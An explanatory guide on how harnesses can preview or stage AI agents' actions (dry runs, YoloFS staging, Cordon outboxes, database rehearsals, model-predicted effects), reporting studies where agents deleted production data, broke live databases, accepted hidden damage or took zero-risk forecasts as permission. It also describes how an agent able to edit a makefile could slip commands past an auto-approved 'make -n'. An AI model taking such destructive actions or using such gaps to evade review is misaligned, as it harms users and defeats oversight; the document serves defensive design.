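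- **Locks.** Until the rollback, other sessions can read the three customers, but anyone who tries to change one of them or add an order for one has to wait. A dry run of `DROP TABLE` blocks even readers. The harness should collect its figures and roll back at once, never keeping the transaction open while a person decides.
- **Calls to outside systems.** If a trigger charges a card or writes to a different database, the rollback can't reverse it.

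A preview can also omit effects outside the database. PostgreSQL lets a trigger notify other programs of a change, but it delivers the notification only after a commit. If one of those programs emails each customer whose record is deleted, the dry run sends no emails and doesn't show that the real call would.

SQL written by an agent may contain its own `COMMIT`. If the harness runs that SQL between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`, the agent's `COMMIT` makes the deletion permanent before the rollback runs. The harness should accept one statement at a time and reject any that control the transaction.

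Previewing a statement by running it and rolling it back isn't safe on every database. PostgreSQL can roll back a `DROP TABLE`, but MySQL commits automatically when it runs one, so the preview would delete the table. PostgreSQL doesn't allow `DROP DATABASE` inside a transaction, so this method can't preview it. A dry run that deletes fifty million rows can also take as long as the real deletion and slow down the server for everyone else.

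### One code path with a guard at the effect

Most tools can't rely on a database for previews, so their developers have to write a dry-run mode. If they write it as a separate function that lists what the real one would do, which is the obvious way, the preview can become wrong when someone changes only the real function. Suppose `delete_files` uses one function to delete matching files and another to list them, and both skip hidden files. If the developer later makes the deletion include hidden files but forgets to update the listing, the preview will omit every hidden file that the call deletes, without raising an error.

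Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, part of a guide to designing command-line programs for agents, recommends running both modes through the same code. The only difference should be a guard around the lines that write to disk, contact the network or send messages. In Python, the deletion tool might look like this:

```python
def delete_files(folder, pattern, dry_run):
    for file in find_matches(folder, pattern):
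        report("delete", file)
        if not dry_run:
            file.unlink()
```

The last line deletes the file, and the dry run skips only that line. If the developer changes `find_matches` to include hidden files, the preview will include them too.

Kubernetes follows this approach in its server-side dry run. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, describes requests taking the normal path until they reach the storage layer, which reports success without saving. Skipping the save wasn't enough, because some admission controllers had side effects of their own. The quota controller, for instance, adjusts the remaining quota as it checks a request. The design therefore called for reviewing every built-in controller and changing any that had side effects. Nobody could do this for plugins from outside the project, so the server refuses a dry run that would involve a plugin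 not declared safe for it.

A forgotten guard does more harm than an outdated listing function because the dry run then carries out the effect. If a developer adds an unguarded line to `delete_files` that emails each file's owner, every preview sends the emails. It's safer to route all effects through a few shared functions that contain the guard, as Kubernetes does with storage, than to rely on each developer to remember it.

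A shared path also can't predict problems that appear only when the program makes the change. For example, a file may be locked, but the dry run won't detect this because it never tries to delete the file. Steps that depend on earlier changes are harder to preview. If `delete_files` also removed any folders left empty, the dry run would find the files still in their folders and report that no folders would be removed. To get this right, the program has to track the changes it skipped and account for them in later steps, which amounts to a small simulation of the file system.

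### A dry run that carries out commands

GNU make, a long-established program for building software, shows how a dry run can itself be risky. It reads commands from a makefile, and `make -n` prints them instead of running them. But it does run any line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`, which developers use to start make again for another part of the project. Without that exception, the dry run couldn't list the commands of the inner make. The trouble is that make runs the whole line. Take this one:

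`rm -rf build && $(MAKE) all`

Here `make -n` really deletes the `build` folder. It then starts the inner `make`, which inherits the `-n` option and only prints its commands. A makefile can also contain shell commands that `make` runs while reading the file, before it processes any target.

If a harness automatically approves `make -n` as a dry run, an agent that can edit the makefile can run any command by putting a `+` in front of it, because `make` executes those lines even with `-n`. The harness should treat `make -n` as a command that can change things, and either ask for approval or run it in a sandbox. The output is also a weak preview because it lists only commands.

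| Method | What it predicts | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check (EC2 `DryRun`) | Whether the caller may make the request | All effects, plus failures from limits or lack of capacity | An extra request, which some AWS services bill at the normal rate |
| Google's `validate_only` guideline | The response to the real request | Effects that the response doesn't report, and generated IDs | Work by the service's developers; some services return only errors |
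| Kubernetes client-side dry run | The object that `kubectl` would send | Everything the server would add, change or reject | Very little |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The object that the server would store | What controllers do afterwards, such as deleting a disk | Credentials that could make the real change |
| `terraform plan` | Changes to the objects that Terraform manages | Scripts, unmanaged objects and values known only after apply | Requests to read every object, and some false alarms |
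| Transaction and rollback | Changed rows, including cascades and triggers | Effects that start only after a commit | The full work of the change, locks, lost sequence numbers and any outside calls |
| Shared code path with guards | The effects that the code reports before skipping them | Errors in the effect itself, and steps that depend on skipped changes | Careful maintenance, since a missing guard causes a real effect |
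| `make -n` | The commands that make would run | What those commands do | Real execution of some lines |

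## Running the action on staged state or on a copy

A dry run exists only if a developer has written one, and most programs that an agent starts have none. A build script or a code formatter can't list in advance the files it will change. A harness can still get that list by *staging* the changes, which means letting the program run but keeping them apart from the user's real files until someone commits them. (This is unrelated to a staging environment, like the one in which the PocketOS agent was working.) The reviewer sees what the program changed rather than a forecast. Staging is similar to a database transaction, except that staged files can wait for a person to decide, while a transaction can't because of its locks.

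When no mechanism can keep an action's changes separate from the real system, the harness can run the action on a copy of that system and observe what happens. This is called a *rehearsal*.

### How YoloFS stages files

After studying misuse reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. The harness runs every shell command with YoloFS as its entire filesystem, so a compiler, a Python script and `rm` all go through it. The agent sees its own changes as if they had taken effect, while the user's files stay unchanged.

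YoloFS keeps track of the changes with three structures:

- The **file store** holds the contents of every file that the agent creates or changes, each under a number.
- The **override tree** records where the contents of each changed path now come from. That can be a file in the store, some other place on the real disk, or nowhere, if the agent deleted the path. Any path without an entry comes from the real disk as usual.
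- The **journal** is a list of every change to the override tree, in order. YoloFS only ever adds to it.

Suppose a folder `a` contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`, and the agent performs six operations:

| Operation | Added to the journal | Effect on the override tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` staged as file 1 | `a/x` points to file 1 in the store |
| 2. Write new text to `a/x` | Nothing | None, because the text goes straight into file 1 |
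| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` deleted | `a/y` points to nothing |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename | `a/y` points to file 1, and `a/x` to nothing |
| 5. Create a folder `c` | `c` staged as item 2 | `c` points to item 2, an empty folder |
| 6. Rename `a` to `c/b` | Rename | `c/b` points to the real folder `a`, and `a` to nothing |

The agent now finds `y` and `z` in `c/b`. On the real disk, `a` still holds its three original files. The last step copies nothing, however large `a` is, because the tree can point to a folder on the real disk. By contrast, OverlayFS, the standard Linux tool for layering changes over existing files, copies a whole file when a program renames it.

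When the user runs `yolo review`, a program replays the journal, rebuilds the tree and compares it with the disk. It reports the net changes: `a` became `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The agent deleted the old `y` and moved a rewritten `x` into its place, but "`y` changed" describes what the user will end up with.

The user can then commit the changes, abort them or leave them staged. A commit installs the stored files at their final paths and carries out the moves and deletions. If two files have swapped names, it moves them through temporary paths so that neither overwrites the other. An abort discards the store, the journal and the tree. The agent can neither commit nor abort, because the kernel rejects a commit request from any process running inside YoloFS.

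YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it doesn't like the result. The journal keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can see what the agent undid, and the agent can return to those steps if undoing them was a mistake.

### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code checker deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the source it had just packaged. In three projects, the agent could find the destructive code by reading one script. In the others, that code was behind a chain of scripts or inside a compiled program with no source code. The agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, had no instructions to look for destructive changes.

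Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the earlier snapshot in 8. It did this even for two of the three compiled programs, because it no longer had to understand the program. It only had to recognize that deleting two files was odd for a code checker.

In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged this "safe and expected for a dependency installation." So an accurate list of changes was enough only when the damage didn't look like part of the task.

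YoloFS still held those changes back, so a user could have rejected them. Nobody tested whether a user would, because a script answered all the prompts and no person reviewed the staged changes. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the list of changes short. A real build can create thousands of files, and one deleted source file is easy to overlook among them.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying a file or searching a folder. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Inside the project folder, the average fell from 0.8 to zero, because YoloFS lets the agent change anything there and prompts only for paths outside it.

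Codex did equally well on both measures without staging anything, completing every task with 0.4 prompts per task. It allows writes inside the project and asks the user when a command has to leave its sandbox. The advantage of YoloFS is that the user can still undo the writes. The prompt count covers only the points at which the agent had to stop and wait, so it leaves out the time the user spends reviewing staged changes at the end.

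### Previews for documents and spreadsheets

The obvious preview of a staged change to program code is a list of the lines removed and added. The same method produces nothing readable for a spreadsheet, and "`budget.xlsx` modified" doesn't show whether the agent corrected a typo or wiped a column.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that chooses the preview by file type. It shows a line-by-line comparison for text files, a list of changed rows and cells for spreadsheets, the changed slides for presentations, and a document preview for word-processing files. For files it can't compare, it shows pictures or previews of the file before and after the change.

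The workspace keeps the accepted files separate from a journal of proposed edits. Each edit includes a *hash* of the file version the agent was working from, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the accepted file has changed since then, the hashes don't match, and the system leaves the edit for the agent or a reviewer to resolve instead of applying it.

Agents usually search Office files through text that a separate program has extracted, and after an edit, that text is out of date until the program runs again. If an agent changes cell B12 of a budget and immediately searches for it, the search may return the old figure. StagedWorkspace labels such results stale. A preview should therefore compare the files themselves, not their extracted text.

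Hua and colleagues tested whether previews help, using 57 file-editing tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in consulting, investment banking and law. Three models attempted each task three times in each of two conditions. The system recorded the agent's edits in both conditions, but the agent could look at the comparison before submitting the file in only one of them.

| Model | Score without the comparison | Score with it |
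|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48.1 | 51.9 |

All three scores rose, but the evidence is weak. The main results include no margins of error for this test. Differences measured on the whole benchmark, which has about eight times as many tasks, had margins of 3 to 6 points, so the two smaller gains here could be chance. The agents were also checking their own work, and the score measures the quality of the finished file, so the result is weak evidence about whether a person given the same comparison would stop a harmful edit.

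### Why reading a secret can't wait for review

Staging works for file changes because they can be made in one place and applied to another after review. It can't hold back what a command reads. By the time of the review, the model has already received any password that a command printed, and a build script may have sent an SSH key over the network. Neither would appear in the list of changed files.

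YoloFS therefore decides on reads before they happen. Each path follows its own rule or, if it has none, the rule of the nearest folder above it. A rule can allow everything, allow only reading, block all access, or ask the user about either every access or only writes. By default, YoloFS asks about the user's home directory. In the earlier `cargo build` example, when the malicious script tries to open `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the kernel pauses it, and the user sees the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the read fails.

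That question is much better than "Run `cargo build`?" because few people expect a compiler to need their SSH key. The user is asked at the moment of access, so nobody has to anticipate it. The user can also make the answer a permanent rule for that path, whichever command touches it.

YoloFS leaves two gaps to plan for. It allows access inside the project without prompting, so a file of passwords in the project folder needs its own rule. It also controls only files, so it doesn't govern where a program sends data it has permission to read.

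### An outbox for messages and payments

Actions that affect outside systems have the same problem. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, notes that restoring a snapshot of the file system can't un-send a web request. If an agent has rented a server, undoing that means asking the provider to shut it down. Many actions can't be undone with another request, so the harness has to hold the original request before sending it.

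Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, do this with an *outbox*. Their system, Cordon, treats a whole task as one unit. It applies file changes to a separate version of the workspace, and when the agent calls a tool that would send a message or contact a service, it puts the request in the outbox. Each entry records:

- the destination and the content
- which earlier results the content came from
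- whether the agent has the authority to send it
- an *idempotency key*, an identifier that helps to prevent sending the same request twice
- whether the request is pending, released or cancelled

At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox together. It then commits the changes and releases the messages, discards them all, or holds an action for a person to approve.

Cordon records where content came from, which a reviewer could not easily reconstruct. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, and a reviewer who looked only at the message might not recognise the key in it. Cordon can stop the message because it has recorded that the message derives from the summary and the summary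 from the logs. The same rule can also stop a message that is harmless because the agent has already removed the key.

An outbox gives a weaker preview than a staging area for files because the reviewer sees exactly what would be sent and to whom, but not the result, as they would with files. The bank can still decline a payment, for example, and a customer can still misread an email. After release, Cordon can only keep a record and help with repairs. If it crashes while sending a request, it resends the request only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

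Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led the agent to do something harmful, such as changing sensitive files, sending out secrets or deleting large numbers of files. With no protection, all 45 harms happened. Imitations of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the imitations themselves and designed the workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that Cordon works on the cases it was meant for, not how often it would catch an accident nobody had thought of.

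The overhead looks moderate. When every risky action went through approval, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Success rates didn't fall on subsets of two standard benchmarks of ordinary agent work. Cordon also restored files more reliably than Git, which many developers count on to undo an agent's work. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon left no differences behind, while Git's `restore` and `reset` commands left a median of 73 because they ignore files the user hasn't told Git to track.

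Cordon can hold back only what passes through it, so it rejects tools whose effects it can't observe or records them as violations. To save time, it also leaves some busy folders out of its snapshots of a command's work, including `.git`, where Git keeps a project's history. Damage to that history might not show up in the list of changes.

### When the next step needs an answer

An outbox causes problems when the agent needs to know how the recipient responded. Suppose an agent arranging a site visit has to email a customer two possible dates, then book an engineer for the one the customer picks. The customer can't reply while the email is still in the outbox, so the agent can't book the engineer.

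The first danger is that the agent mistakes a held email for a sent one. If the harness reports it as sent, the agent may wait for a reply, write a reminder, or tell its user that the customer isn't responding. The harness has to return a result showing that the message is on hold and that nobody has received it.

An agent that knows its question to the customer is only staged can guess the answer and carry on. The outbox then holds both the question and a booking that assumes the reply. If the reviewer approves the whole batch, the engineer is booked for a date the customer never chose. Using a model to play the customer doesn't solve this, because its answer is also a guess, and every action staged afterward depends on it.

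Stopping is safer. The agent pauses at the question, the reviewer approves only the email, and the rest of the task begins when the real answer arrives. This means more interruptions, and the reviewer has to approve the email without seeing what the agent will do with the reply. Nobody can take the email back if the later steps go badly.

An agent can sometimes continue without a tool's response. If it creates an order and then attaches the order number to an invoice, it doesn't need to know the number. The harness can use a placeholder and fill in the real value on release, much as Terraform shows "(known after apply)". A placeholder doesn't work when the agent must decide something based on the value, such as whether a price fits the budget. Designers should check whether agents use each outward tool's response to choose their next step. If they do, the call needs its own review and an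 early release, or a substitute that creates no commitment, such as a price quote.

### Rehearsing database changes

Staging shows how a change affects the data, but on a busy database the greater danger is often that the change delays other users. A correct command can make their queries wait for minutes, and comparing the data before and after wouldn't reveal the delay. Running the command in a transaction on the live server and rolling it back doesn't avoid the problem, because the trial run itself would make those queries wait.

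In a rehearsal, the harness runs the command on a copy and measures the effects, however destructive. The drawback is that approval doesn't commit the result the reviewer saw. The command has to run again on the real system, and the result may differ wherever that system differs from the copy.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (23 November 2026) reports the largest recent test of this method for AI agents. The test gave leading models maintenance tasks on live PostgreSQL clusters while other programs were using them. Each cluster had two servers, or *nodes*: a primary, which accepts changes, and a standby, which keeps a copy of the primary's data.

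The models, including the strongest, did measurable harm 13 times when acting alone. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but one task had an unstated condition that the database must not restart, and Fable violated it in all five attempts. Three attempts broke the live primary. In the other two, a limit the model had set for itself stopped the change during a rehearsal.

PostgresAI proposes dividing the work between two models and a conventional program. One model, the Analyst, investigates and drafts a change. The program, called the Actor, rehearses each step on a two-node copy of the database. The second model, the Auditor, reads the measurements and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. Only the Actor can write to the production database, and it applies only approved steps. In some cases it halts a change without consulting a model, including when a query fails on the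 copy, a command gets stuck waiting for a lock, or the change stops the standby from keeping up.

PostgresAI then ran the models' recorded changes through this procedure, which blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others.

Those figures come from a retrospective test, in which the procedure judged changes that the models had already made without it. The test was also in-sample, meaning that PostgresAI evaluated the procedure on the same runs it had been studying. The 378 include changes that nobody had classified as safe or harmful, so the 377 approvals don't establish how rarely the procedure stops good work. The test included only 13 harms, and even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share blocked would run from 64% to nearly 100%. PostgresAI also has an interest in the result, since it sells a service that rehearses changes on a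 full copy of the customer's data.

The individual failures are more useful to a designer than the totals.

#### The small table

One harmful change used `SET NOT NULL`, which forbids empty values in a column. PostgreSQL normally checks every row before accepting the new rule, and nobody else can read or change the table during the check. The copy's table was small, so the check took almost no time and the test passed. The reviewing model, GLM-5.3, treated this result as proof that the change was safe and approved it.

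The rehearsal was accurate for the copy, but checking a table takes longer the more rows it has, so a table a thousand times larger stays blocked for roughly a thousand times as long. Queries can start waiting even before the check begins. If a slow report is already reading the table, the command has to queue behind it, and every later query queues behind the command.

A preview can guard against this by reporting the cause of a delay as well as its length. To use invented figures, "Finished in 20 milliseconds" is reassuring, but "Blocks all access while it checks every row; 5,000 rows here, 400 million in production" would have given the reviewer a reason to refuse. The harness can look up which lock a command takes and how large the real table is, so the reviewing model doesn't have to work out either.

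#### The index that looked unused

An index speeds up searches in a table, but maintaining an unused one wastes space and time. PostgreSQL counts how often queries use each index, and Grok 4.7 dropped some indexes whose count was zero on the primary server. But each server keeps its own count, and a *read replica*, a second server that answers queries to take load off the primary, was relying on those indexes. The replica mirrors the primary, so it lost them too, and its queries became very slow.

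The checks covered only the primary, where the change was harmless. To expose the problem, the copy would have needed a replica, and someone would have had to send that replica the queries the real one receives and measure how long they took.

#### Reviewers and noisy evidence

Measurements from the copy helped most of the reviewing models, which withdrew unfounded objections. But measurements from a working database fluctuate, and Claude Haiku 5.5 treated the fluctuations as warnings and blocked almost everything. One remedy would be to also run the copy for a while without the change and show both sets of figures, so that the reviewer can see how much the figures vary on their own.

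### What a copy must share with production

A copy much smaller than production can also hide how long an action will take and what it will disrupt. Deleting a table takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows, but in one of PostgresAI's scenarios, the production table holds 5.1 tebibytes, and deleting it can stall the standby. If a full-size copy is too expensive, the preview should show both sizes and leave out any estimate of duration.

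A copy without realistic **traffic** can hide the harm a command would do. On an idle copy, a command that blocks access to a table delays nobody. PostgresAI also describes a database function that creates a temporary table each time it runs. The function works well when no other sessions are open but causes congestion when there are thousands of connections, even idle ones. A realistic rehearsal therefore needs the right number of connections as well as the right queries.

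Which failures are possible depends on the topology, the arrangement of servers. For example, one PostgreSQL setting limits how many locks the server can track. If an administrator raises it on the primary before the standby, the standby stops applying changes until it restarts with a value at least as high. A copy with a single server can't reproduce this failure. Server names can matter too. Another setting lists the standbys that must confirm each change, and if no standby's name matches the list, the primary waits indefinitely for confirmation.

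**Permissions** are easy to get wrong because the person who sets up a copy usually works as its administrator. Suppose production uses *row-level security*, which limits the rows that each account can see, and the agent's account can see only one region's customers. A command to delete inactive customers would remove only that region's in production, but every region's in a rehearsal run by an administrator. A command can also succeed on the copy and then fail in production for lack of permission, halfway through a series of changes. The rehearsal should use an account with the same rights as the one that will run the real command.

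The copy's access to the outside world, by contrast, must differ from the original's. A faithful copy of an application includes its passwords for the mail server and the payment provider, and a rehearsal that uses them will email real customers and charge real cards. Copies can also contain the address of the live database, which is how a test command wiped production records in the rebuilt Replit accident. Before the first rehearsal, the designer should replace those credentials and block the copy's connections to production. A stand-in mail server that records messages without delivering them is better than no mail server, because the application keeps working and the reviewer gets a list of the emails the real run would send.

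## Asking a language model to predict the effects

Some calls can't be previewed with any of these methods. An outside company's booking service, for example, may have no dry-run mode, and the harness can neither stage the service's changes nor copy its database. The harness can still ask a language model to predict the call's result from the tool's description, the call's arguments and whatever the harness could read about the current state.

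*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term *language world model* for a model that generates an environment's next output from the history so far and the agent's latest action. The paper covers seven kinds of action, including MCP tool calls. The method needs little more than a description of the tool, so it works for almost any tool. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains that agents could benefit from such predictions because each tool call changes a hidden state that the agent can't observe directly. However, the model making the prediction usually can't observe that state either.

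A harness can ask the model what kinds of effect a tool can have, or what a particular call will do now. The tool's description may be enough to answer the first question, since it shows, for example, that `delete_files` deletes files. But to predict whether a call will delete `contract.bak`, the model also needs information about what is in the folder.

### What kinds of effect a tool can have

EffectWorld's developers labelled every tool's effects by hand. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 write similar labels for MCP tools. The model read each tool's name, description and input format, and chose one or more types of action, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. It also labelled any sensitive data the tool handles and noted whether the tool affects other people, money or the physical world.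 Three people independently labelled 120 tools from the same text. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test its labels.

On those 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels 69.0% of the time, and its main action matched 90.0% of the time. The 90.0% figure overstates accuracy for a preview, because the label "create" alone could count as correct for a tool that creates a calendar event and emails the guests. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on ordinary tools may be higher. Neither the model nor the human labellers ran the tools, so if a description leaves out an effect, their labels can match and still be wrong.

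Yan also simulated a user who forbids one type of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Its labels also varied. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels from one run to the next. Yan concludes that the labels are "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary" on their own. (The study's experiment with users relied on labels checked by hand.)

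Labels of this kind still make a good first draft. A harness can generate them once, when it first connects to a tool, and a person can correct them before any call runs.

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) asked models for more detail. The models wrote a *contract* for each of 100 invented tools, listing what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces and whether its risk is low, medium or high. Babu and Iyer scored the lists with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a list omits correct items or includes wrong ones. Given the tools' documentation, the models identified what the tools need almost perfectly, but they averaged only 0.77 on what the tools produce. For example, one documented calendar search seemed to produce a list of events, but the next tool needed the ID of a particular event.

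Adding records of earlier runs, which show the state before and after each call, fixed most of these errors. With both documentation and records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on what the tools produce and got 77% of the contracts entirely right. Babu and Iyer then used the model's contracts to decide which tool to offer an agent at each step. The agents completed 98.0% of their tasks, compared with 99.0% using the correct contracts and 77.5% when they could choose from all 100 tools.

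This is good evidence that contracts help agents pick the right tool, but it is less informative about previews. The "effects" in these contracts are mostly things that let a task continue, such as an event ID, rather than damage a reviewer would want to prevent. The risk rating is closer to what a reviewer needs, but the models got it right only about two-thirds of the time when working from descriptions or documentation. The records also came mainly from successful runs with simulated tools, where a rare side effect would never appear. Babu and Iyer want people to be able to review the contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

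### What this call will do now

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator that lets an agent practise a task before using the real tools. It handles each practice call in several steps:

1. Fixed rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
2. A model checks whether the arguments make sense. For example, a stock-price tool may need the ticker "AAPL", not "Apple Inc."
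3. A model writes the response that the real tool might give.
4. A model updates a written summary of the task's state, such as "apples in cart: 2".

When the agent finishes, another model compares the summary with what the user asked for. If something is missing, the agent gets an explanation and tries again from the original state. Once an attempt passes, the agent carries out the task with the real tools, using the successful plan as a guide.

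Every model Zhang and colleagues tested improved with practice. GPT-5.5's score rose from 75.6% to 81.1% on BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark, and from 85.5% to 87.9% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

These gains don't show that the simulated responses were correct. Zhang and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with, so they tested whether a model could use them to tell successful attempts from failed ones. The model recognized 96.7% of the successes when given real tool results and 91.3% when given simulated ones. It caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases. Gecko can tolerate such errors because the agent later sees the real tools' responses and can adjust, but a reviewer who approves a deletion because of a simulated result has no later chance to correct the mistake.

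The simulator also works poorly for tools that depend on a hidden or changing database. For example, a model can't deduce an airline's available seats from a description of its booking tool. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the read-only tools for real and simulated only the tools that change something. A preview should do the same wherever it can. The harness can look up the fare and the cancellation terms, so the model only has to predict what the booking would change.

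OpenAI has gone further in supplying a simulator with real information. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to estimate how often a new model would misbehave. They replayed old conversations with the new model, but couldn't let it act on live systems, so another model simulated the tools. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the simulator could consult:

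- the original session, including the results its tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only versions of network services

A third model then compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation used all four sources, close to the 50% expected by chance.

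That is an impressive result for realism, but a realistic response can still be wrong about what a particular call would do. Suppose a real deletion would return "43 files deleted" and the simulator writes "41 files deleted". Both look equally real, and the difference hardly matters for estimating how often a model misbehaves over thousands of sessions. But it could matter to someone deciding whether to approve the deletion, because the two files missing from the preview could be `customers.bak` and `contract.bak`. Some of the improvement also came from letting the simulator run commands on the copied code and return the actual results instead of predicting them.

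### How accurate the predicted changes are

The most direct measurement comes from *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study used a test installation of ServiceNow, a system for managing a company's equipment, support requests and user accounts. The installation had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that react automatically to changes in the data. In one recorded example, an update led to 88 changes across four tables.

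In one example, an agent assigns a laptop to an employee who has the right security clearance for it. The employee now has more than three assets, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent receives only confirmation that the assignment succeeded.

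Gupta and colleagues gave three models the tool descriptions, the table structure, some worked examples and a sequence of one to five calls. The models had to list every resulting change, with its table, column, old value and new value. The score was the number of changes in both the predicted and the real list, divided by the number in either. If a call makes ten changes and a model lists six, four of them correct, the model scores 4 out of 12, or 33%.

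| Model | Score for one call | Average score for one to five calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 22% |

For single calls, no model ever produced a completely correct list of changes. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few, and the models sometimes invented changes.

The scoring was so strict that a model got no credit for writing "0" where the database had "False", a difference that wouldn't matter to a reviewer. The models also had no information about the starting state when predicting a single call, which may explain some of the errors. These models are about a year old, and a newer one might do better, but each installation has its own rules, and any model without access to them has to guess what they do.

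A second test suggests that predicting the tool's response, as Gecko does, would not be enough even if the prediction were perfect. Gupta and colleagues showed models a series of calls that had broken a company rule and asked which rule and which call. With the tools' real responses, the models answered correctly in only 4% to 6% of cases, because the responses didn't contain the information they needed. With a log of what had changed in the database, they answered correctly in 24% to 42%. A preview model should therefore predict changes to the data, and the harness should give it any available relevant rules or logs of similar past calls.

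### A wrong prediction can look like an observation

A failed dry run usually produces an error or no output, but a language model that lacks information can still produce a complete answer. Without access to the folder in the `delete_files` example, it might write "12 files will be deleted, all in `build/`." This looks like a real search result, and the exact number suggests that something counted the files. A reviewer who sees it has less reason to check the folder than one who sees no preview. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that confidently wrong simulators "can be worse than none".

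Omissions are harder to notice than invented details. If the model doesn't know about the workflow that lowers an employee's clearance, its preview of the laptop assignment will be clear and accurate but won't mention the lower clearance. A tool's description can also mislead the model. The developer of a malicious mail server that secretly adds a recipient can describe it as an ordinary mail server. Yan didn't test the labels against deliberately misleading descriptions.

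Agents can treat a reassuring prediction as permission to act. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues let agents consult a model that forecast the risks of their next action. In three of the cases they describe, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead with its existing plan. One of these agents took the forecast as confirmation that it could publish something. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

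### Using predictions to warn, not to approve

A predicted danger is useful even when the prediction is uncertain, because the harness can check it. In the PocketOS case, a model that had read Railway's documentation could have predicted that the backups might be deleted too, and the harness could then have put that warning at the top of the preview. If a predicted danger turns out not to exist, the result is a lookup or an unnecessary question.

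The harness has nothing to check when a model predicts that nothing will go wrong, as the PocketOS agent did when it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

Zhao and colleagues provide some support for using predictions as warnings. They compared agents that had the option of consulting predictions with agents whose actions were blocked whenever the predicted outcome was bad. On simulated office work, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, while optional predictions changed them by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Agents with the option consulted a prediction in fewer than half of these tasks, so the harness should request the prediction itself.

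But blocking used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), and one model's task-completion score fell by 8 points. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely rose for one model and fell for the other three. The safety score can also be misleading, because an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule. When the researchers reversed the forecasts for one model, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe, its safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7.

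When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with results from running each action in a sandbox, the same model's safety score didn't improve. It was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for the forecasts. Each sandbox run checked only one action, and later actions could still cause harm.

Letting a model's predictions approve calls automatically is risky because even a model that is usually right can make its mistakes mostly on the calls that matter. Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky actions, because harmless actions were so common. Gupta and colleagues' models did badly on hidden chains of effects, which reviewers are also least likely to spot. Since most calls are harmless, automatic approval would spare users many pointless prompts, but a harness can reduce prompts more safely by approving calls that fixed rules or an actual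 dry run show to be harmless.

A prediction should be able to add a check but never remove one. If the model predicts that a normally approved call may delete something, the harness should first try to confirm this with a read-only request. It should ask the user only if the result confirms the danger or is inconclusive.

### Labelling a prediction

A general notice that "AI-generated previews may contain mistakes" doesn't help a reviewer decide which line to doubt. Many previews will mix facts from the call, facts that the harness looked up and guesses by a model, so each line needs its own source. For the laptop assignment, a preview might look like this:

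| Effect | Source |
|---|---|
| Assigns laptop D to employee X | The call's arguments |
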